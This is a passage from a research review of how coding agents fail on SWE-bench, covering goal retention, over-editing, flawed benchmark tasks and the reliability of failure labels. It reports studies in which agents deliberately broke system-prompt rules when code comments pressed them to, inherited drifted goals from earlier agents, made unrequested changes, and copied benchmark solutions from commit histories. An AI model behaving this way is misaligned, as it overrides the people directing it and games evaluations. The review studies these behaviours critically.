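The small differences between models are uncertain. When a second reviewer labeled a fifth of the operations, the two reviewers disagreed on 7.7% of the main agent's goal labels, which is higher than the share of deviations in most of these results. Cohen's kappa was only 0.44, partly because almost every label was "aligned". Bai and colleagues do not report agreement on the main agent's plan labels, which the 91.4% figure depends on.

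An agent can also forget requirements and still have high goal retention. If it never builds the pause menu but spends every operation on other parts of the right game, all of its operations would count as aligned. GLM-5.3 had 100% goal retention but scored only 51.2 out of 100 on tests of the game's rules. The tests don't show how many of the missing features it had forgotten, but the goal retention measure could not have detected any forgotten features.

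The setup also made it easier for the agents to keep to their goal. They worked from a written plan, gave individual parts to sub-agents and recorded their progress in a file. An agent without these aids might drift from its goal more.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Researchers can study changed goals more directly by giving an agent a reason to abandon an instruction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In each run, the agent received 12 requests to add features to a small codebase. An instruction file in its system prompt set a rule that favored one value over another, such as speed over security.

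The pressure came from code comments against the rule, which ranged from mild ones, such as a colleague's tip, to claims that auditors or the legal department had forbidden what the rule required. After each request, a program searched the new code for a pattern that showed whether the agent had followed the rule.

Saebo and colleagues tested three pairs of opposing rules, running each model ten times in each condition. The table shows how often two of the models broke each rule under pressure.

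| Rule in the system prompt | Comments argue for | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send user records without anonymizing them | Privacy | Nearly always | Often |
| Anonymize user records | More useful data | Almost never | Almost never |
| Write test passwords into the code | Security | Increasingly often | Increasingly often |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Rarely | Rarely |
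| Rely on an earlier login check | Security | From 0% to 100% by the ninth request | Rarely |
| Check the login again each time | Speed | Much less often | Rarely |

Both models broke rules mainly when the comments favored privacy or security. By contrast, Grok's only clearly deliberate violations in the privacy experiments occurred when the rule required anonymous records and the comments favored complete data.

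Two controls help separate a preference for one value from forgetting the rule. In one, the agents received the same rule and requests without the comments. GPT-5 mini's rule told it to send records without anonymizing them. It never broke this rule without the comments, but broke it nearly every time when they pressured it to. If it had forgotten the rule as the conversation grew, it should have broken it in both conditions.

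The other control reverses the rule and the comments. An agent that tends to forget rules, or to obey any comment it reads, should break the rule at similar rates in both versions, but neither model did.

These controls don't fully rule out forgetting. An agent that forgets a rule may return to its usual habits, and if those habits are secure, it will break only the insecure rules. The password experiment is vulnerable to this problem because the program counts a missing password as breaking one rule and following the opposite one. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the passwords even without any comments.

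Saebo and colleagues therefore also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each violation was intentional. It mostly found no clear intent when the agents left out passwords without pressure, so forgetting is a plausible explanation for those violations. In the login experiment, the rule told agents not to call the function that checks a login. The judge found that by the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was explicitly planning to break this rule in every run, so it had not forgotten the rule.

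This is closer to a changed objective than to lost state, although the agent gave up only one condition and kept working on the requested features. It may also have believed the comments. An agent that reads in a comment that the legal department has banned raw data "effective immediately" could reasonably conclude that its instructions are out of date, but accepting that claim without asking the user would be an unverified assumption. The comments combine arguments with claims of authority, so the experiment can't show which persuaded the agents.

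Agents can also pick up a changed goal from earlier work in their context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models kept their assigned goal under pressure in a simulated stock-trading task. But several of these models continued some of GPT-4o-mini's behavior when they took over from it after it had drifted. Unclear instructions caused part of the measured drift. GPT-5 mini often failed to sell the shares it already held until the prompt specified that its goal applied to those too, which suggests it had misread the task. The study doesn't cover coding, but an agent that takes over another's half-finished patch could inherit a changed goal in the same way.

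### Unrequested changes in SWE-bench patches

Scope creep is hard to see in SWE-bench results. If an agent fixes the bug but also renames several variables and adds a new option, the patch will still pass the hidden tests as long as the required behavior works. Low edit precision in the TRAJEVAL study is weak evidence of scope creep, since edits in the wrong place also lower precision. That study's "scope/completeness" theme covers fixes that do too little rather than too much.

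Unnecessary changes are easier to measure when researchers know the smallest possible fix. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) uses small repair tasks where that fix is known, and defines *over-editing* as a working repair that changes more code than necessary. In one case, changing one line was enough, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input checks and handling for missing values.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured unneeded changes in 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified patches written by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. For each patch, a program removed one block of changed lines at a time and ran the task's tests again. If the tests still passed, that block was not needed to pass them.

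Most of the extra material was harmless. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the edits that the tests did not need or could not grade, 61% were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation.

A block of code can be useful even if no test depends on it. For 3,559 such blocks, a model wrote short scripts to compare how three versions of the code behaved: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developers' fix.

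| Effect of removing the block | Share |
|---|---|
| Behavior changes, and the developers' fix matches the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Behavior changes, and the developers' fix matches the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Behavior changes, with mixed results or no match to either version | 8.5% |
| The scripts find no change in behavior | 11.5% |

The 44.6% of blocks are the closest to scope creep, because the agent changed something the developers had left alone. They make up about a tenth of all the code blocks in these patches. In the `skip_blank` example, such a block might make the reader raise an error for rows of unequal length. But the developers' fix is an imperfect measure of what the user wanted, and a maintainer might welcome some of these changes.

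It is also unclear whether agents do more unrequested work than developers. Judged by the tests alone, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary, compared with 14% in a developer's. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as necessary if it matched the developers' behavior, the figures fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers. This comparison favors developers because it measures their patches against themselves. If every block that changes behavior counts as necessary for both groups, agents have a slightly smaller share of unnecessary blocks.

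The amount of unneeded code varied more among the models than between the models and the developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, while Sonnet left 0.34. Across the 18 models, the amount of unneeded code was almost unrelated to the share of tasks solved.

Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the step in which the agent wrote it, which helps with the question of cause. If agents forgot to remove their experiments, much of the unneeded code should come from debugging. If they finished the fix and then moved on to other improvements, it should appear late in the run. Neither pattern was common:

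- Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks while making the fix and 11% while revising it. Only 4% came from debugging steps.
- In runs where the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed, those later edits added only about 2% to the number of code blocks.

In successful runs, agents usually add the extra behavior as part of the fix. They may think the fix needs it, or they may have understood the request too broadly from the start. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every change in a finished patch, the models dropped 40.5% of the blocks that changed behavior the developers had left alone, but only 2.6% of the blocks that the tests needed. The models could recognize some of the additions as unnecessary when they had to justify them, so telling them to review the patch before submitting it might remove a few.

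All of these patches had passed the tests, so the study can't show how often unrequested work makes a run fail. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a run that may have failed for this reason. The task, astropy-14182, was to add a `header_rows` option to the Astropy library's code for writing tables in a text format. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In another run, a reviewing agent asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

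*Adversarial Review* classifies this as scope creep. The agent's objective did grow, but at a reviewer's suggestion, not because the agent forgot the original task. The reviewer's question was reasonable because Astropy can both read and write this format, so a user might expect the new option to work in both directions. If so, the extra work may have been within the scope of the request, and the agent may have failed because it did that work badly.

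## How far the failure labels can be trusted

The agent in astropy-14182 may have failed because it made changes beyond those described in the issue. On other SWE-bench tasks, agents do only what the issue describes and fail because the hidden tests also check for something it doesn't mention. Any sample of failed runs probably includes such cases, and most of the published categories are for mistakes by the agent.

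### Failures that come from the tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests require details of the implementation that a correct fix could lack.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the issue doesn't mention.
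- The other 5.1% have various other problems.

In pylint-4551, for example, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. In sympy-18199, the developers' pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one. Agents often fix that one and then fail the tests for the other two. A judge that compares such a patch with the reference patch could easily label it an incomplete repair.

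OpenAI chose 138 tasks that a model often failed, and about 82 of them were flawed. Those 82 would be only 16% of the 500 Verified tasks if all the others were sound. A study of failures chooses its runs in a similar way, so its sample also contains a larger share of flawed tasks than the full benchmark. As agents improve, they fail fewer of the sound tasks but still fail most of the flawed ones, so flawed tasks make up a growing share of the failures.

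Flawed tasks can inflate the share of failures labeled "wrong solution". In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 tasks, 16 of them flawed. Two agents each fail all 16 with reasonable patches, which a judge labels as wrong solutions. On the sound tasks, 40% of each agent's failures really are wrong solutions.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on sound tasks | 40 | 10 |
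| Wrong solutions among them | 16 | 4 |
| Failures on flawed tasks | 16 | 16 |
| Share of all failures labeled "wrong solution" | 57% | 77% |

The stronger agent seems to have a bigger problem with wrong solutions, although the two agents fail in the same way on the sound tasks.

Real failures do become concentrated in this way. In the data that Mehtiyev and Assunção collected, all 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 Verified tasks. These tasks make up about 13% of the weakest agent's failures but more than half of the strongest agent's. Some of the 55 may just be hard, but flawed tasks would also tend to be in this group.

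The invented example probably exaggerates the problem, since agents also make real mistakes on flawed tasks and sometimes pass them. Jiang and colleagues read a set of failures and judged only 16.5% of them to be reasonable fixes that the tests had rejected.

SWE-bench Pro has similar flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks under a researcher's supervision, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and their labels put the count at 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation to use Pro.

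Some of these flaws help the agent. In 9.4% of the public tasks, the main problem the engineers chose most often was tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so these models must pass at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses about what the tests expect, or copied solutions could explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

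This problem affects older failure analyses less because the agents they studied also failed many sound tasks. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public Pro tasks in the runs that Deng and colleagues labeled, so broken tasks could account for at most 37% of its failures by the lower count, or 46% by the higher one. Anyone doing a new analysis of a model that solves 80% of the tasks would need to check each failing test against the issue before labeling the run.

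### Successful runs with the same faults

A behavior that is common in failed runs may also be common in successful ones. If 66 of 100 failed runs contain repeated cycles of the same actions, but 50 of 100 successful runs do too, cycling looks much less like the main cause of failure than it would from the failed runs alone.

These numbers are invented, but their ratio comes from Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, who found cyclic patterns 32% more prevalent in failed runs than in successful ones. They also looked for what they call "Lucky Passes" among 1,136 successful OpenHands runs by eight models on 47 Verified tasks. A program scored each run in three steps:

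1. It labeled each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (such as bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done. For example, reading a file is exploration at first but verification once the agent has edited that file.
2. It merged other successful runs on the same task into a graph, joining the steps they shared and adding branches where they differed.
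3. It compared the run with this graph and gave it a score from 0 to 100, with deductions for going back and forth between phases or retrying blindly.

Runs that scored below 47 counted as lucky (10.7%), and those that scored at least 70 counted as ideal (20.2%). The remaining 69.1% were in between. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Type of lucky pass | Description | Share |
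|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | The agent makes disorganized attempts until one works | 34.4% |
| Incomplete implementation | The tests don't catch a partial fix | 33.6% |
| Minimal and unverified | The run is short and includes no check | 15.6% |
| Divergent but valid | The agent takes a different approach that also works | 12.3% |
| Excessive exploration | The run is very long and unfocused | 4.1% |

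The label "lucky" is too strong for some of these passes. Runs score higher when they resemble other successful runs, so an unusual but sound approach can score low. Sahoo and colleagues themselves classify 12.3% of the lucky passes as valid alternatives. An agent that skips the final check may still have understood the bug and fixed it correctly the first time.

Incomplete implementations are a better example of luck. They make up 3.6% of successful runs, and many of them would presumably have failed stricter tests and been labeled "incomplete repair". But a program assigned runs to this category partly because they covered little of what other agents had implemented, so some of these patches may be complete fixes that are smaller than the others.

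In brute-force convergence, an agent thrashes much like the confused agents in TRAJEVAL's failed runs, but one of its attempts works. Lucky runs with blind retries wasted 11.4 steps per instance, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs. Because successful runs can thrash too, thrashing alone is a poor explanation of a failure, though it may still lower the chance of success.

### Accounting for task, model and scaffold

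Comparing failed runs with successful ones is not enough, because the two groups also contain different tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the link between run length and failure reversed when they compared runs on the same tasks. Overall, each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones, but within the same tasks, failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps compared with 44.0 for successful ones.

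Three other behaviors were related to how many tasks an agent solved:

- Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68).
- Agents that used more of their first ten steps for editing solved fewer (-0.78).
- Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation solved more (0.50).

These correlations compare 19 agents with different models, so they don't show that reading first causes success. A strong model may both read more before it edits and write better fixes. Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of tasks, but it might have done little better if it had read first. The correlation for validation also has a clear exception, an agent running on Doubao that solved 78.5% of tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

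Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted some agents' habits against the size of the fix, and each agent behaved in much the same way on small and large tasks. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing immediately on all of them. A habit this constant can help explain why one agent solves more tasks than another, but not why the same agent solves one task and fails another.

Liu and colleagues turned runs into graphs and compared resolved and unresolved runs by the same model in the same scaffold. The resolved runs had smaller graphs with less repetition, and they more often went in order from finding the code to patching it to validating the patch. This comparison doesn't hold the task constant, and harder tasks produced larger graphs. Stronger models and more detailed prompts also produced larger graphs, so a large graph can be a sign of thorough work. A run can also succeed without following the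 full sequence, as when DeepSeek-V3 solved django-10973 in nine steps without running any tests.

None of these comparisons holds the task, model and scaffold constant, which would require many runs of the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, and their early monitors did little better than guessing. The behaviors that distinguish failed runs in larger samples may therefore be due in large part to hard tasks and weak models.

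### Signals that change with the scaffold

The same behavior can also be associated with success in one scaffold and failure in another. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 64,380 runs on Verified by 126 combinations of model and scaffold. For each combination, they compared how much of a behavior successful and failed runs showed. Of the 119 combinations with enough data, the table shows how many had more of the behavior in successful runs and how many had less.

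| Behavior | Less of it goes with success | More of it goes with success |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |
| Returns to an earlier pattern of actions | 113 | 3 |
| Short-range backtracking | 102 | 8 |
| Share of turns with an error | 47 | 48 |
| Share of actions that are tests | 29 | 55 |

If errors had no relationship with success, chance would still produce an even split like the 47 to 48 that Ma and colleagues report. They treat this split as direct evidence that errors have opposite meanings for different agents, but their estimate that sampling noise accounts for only about 31% of the variation between combinations is better evidence of real differences.

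The way errors are counted may partly explain this. The program searches the output for signs such as error traces and failing tests, so it presumably counts an error when an agent deliberately reproduces the bug with a script. An agent with many errors could be testing carefully or writing broken code.

The consistent results may also reflect task difficulty, which Ma and colleagues didn't adjust for. Shorter runs succeeded more often in nearly all combinations, but when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, longer runs did. The relationship between backtracking and success could also reverse within tasks, since agents probably backtrack more on hard ones.

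The two studies also seem to disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Ma and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 64% of the differences in how run length relates to success, while the model family explained 10%. But randomly shuffled scaffold labels explained an average of 33% across the behaviors they studied, so the 64% is weaker evidence of the scaffold's influence than it appears. Most scaffolds were also used with only one model family, which makes the effects of scaffold and model hard to separate.

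Mehtiyev and Assunção instead compared which tasks the agents solved. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, well above the roughly two thirds expected by chance for two agents that each solve about 78%. Agents that shared a scaffold but used different models agreed on 47% to 88% of tasks.

These findings are compatible if the model mostly determines whether an agent solves a task and the scaffold has more influence on the steps it takes. In that case, counts of errors, loops or repeated tests from one scaffold may not apply to another, even for the same model.

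### Inferring beliefs from logs

Most distinctions between the five kinds of failure depend on what the agent believed, which researchers have to infer from its actions and written thoughts. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that measures such as run length and validation effort may not capture "underlying cognition". Written thoughts are also imperfect evidence, because the text a model generates before an action need not state the belief that led to the action.

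In the `skip_blank` example, suppose the agent correctly writes that empty cells are `None` and then changes the line to `return all(cell == "" for cell in row)`. Under the working definitions, this is a wrong fix, because the agent described the code correctly just before the edit. But the log would be the same if the edit had come from a general habit of treating empty cells as empty strings, uninfluenced by what the agent had just written. In that case, the agent would have acted on a wrong version of something it had read, which is closer to lost state.

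To help separate them, a researcher could rerun that step many times, varying whether the thought in the context describes empty cells as `None` or as empty strings. If the agent's code changes to match, the thought probably influences the edit. If the code stays the same, the thought is weak evidence of what the agent was acting on.

A log also doesn't show what the model learned in training. In django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning Django versions. OpenAI concludes that the model knew about the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In a separate test, every model could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

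As with Mohammadi and colleagues' results, this means that a fact missing from the log is weaker evidence that the agent assumed it without checking. The model may also remember a different version of the project and use a function that doesn't exist in the task's repository. Someone reading the log could mistake this for a guess or, if the agent had already seen the current code, for forgetting.

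### Several causes under one label

Even when the evidence is good, different labeling methods can give the same run different labels. In matplotlib-23476, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens and saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone saves and reloads the figure. The developers fixed this with three lines in `figure.py` that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found `figure.py` and diagnosed the doubling, but it edited four display files to prevent the doubling itself.

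The SWE-smith rules would label this run "incorrect localization", because the agent didn't change `figure.py`. A model judge could reasonably call it a wrong solution. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe it as a gap in architectural reasoning, which is how they explain 10 of the 12 tasks that needed only small fixes but that no agent solved. Of the five kinds of failure, it is probably a wrong fix.

The tests could also have contributed to the failures in some of these 12 tasks. The tasks have an average of 2.42 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.24 for similarly small tasks that every agent solved. More tests make it more likely that one checks for something the issue didn't mention, although they could also just make a task harder.

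A run can also contain several failures in a row, as in a longer version of the `skip_blank` bug:

1. At step 5, the agent assumes without checking that empty cells are empty strings, and its patch fails a test.
2. At step 9, it opens `cells.py`, sees that empty cells are `None` and corrects the patch, but makes another small mistake.
3. At step 24, while trying to repair that mistake, it writes that empty cells are empty strings and restores its first version.
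4. At step 30, it turns to an unrelated failure in date formatting, and later submits a patch to `dates.py`.

An annotator who marks the first mistake would record an unverified assumption. A judge that reads only the end of the log would see an agent working on dates, and might record a changed objective or a misread task. Neither would record the lost state at step 24. Lost state is especially easy to miss in this way because it can happen only after the agent has learned something, and its consequences may continue long afterwards.

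Giving the run several labels would record the lost state, but not whether it caused the failure. A researcher could test that by resuming the run many times from just before step 24, with and without a reminder of what `cells.py` contains, and comparing how often the agent fixes `is_blank`.
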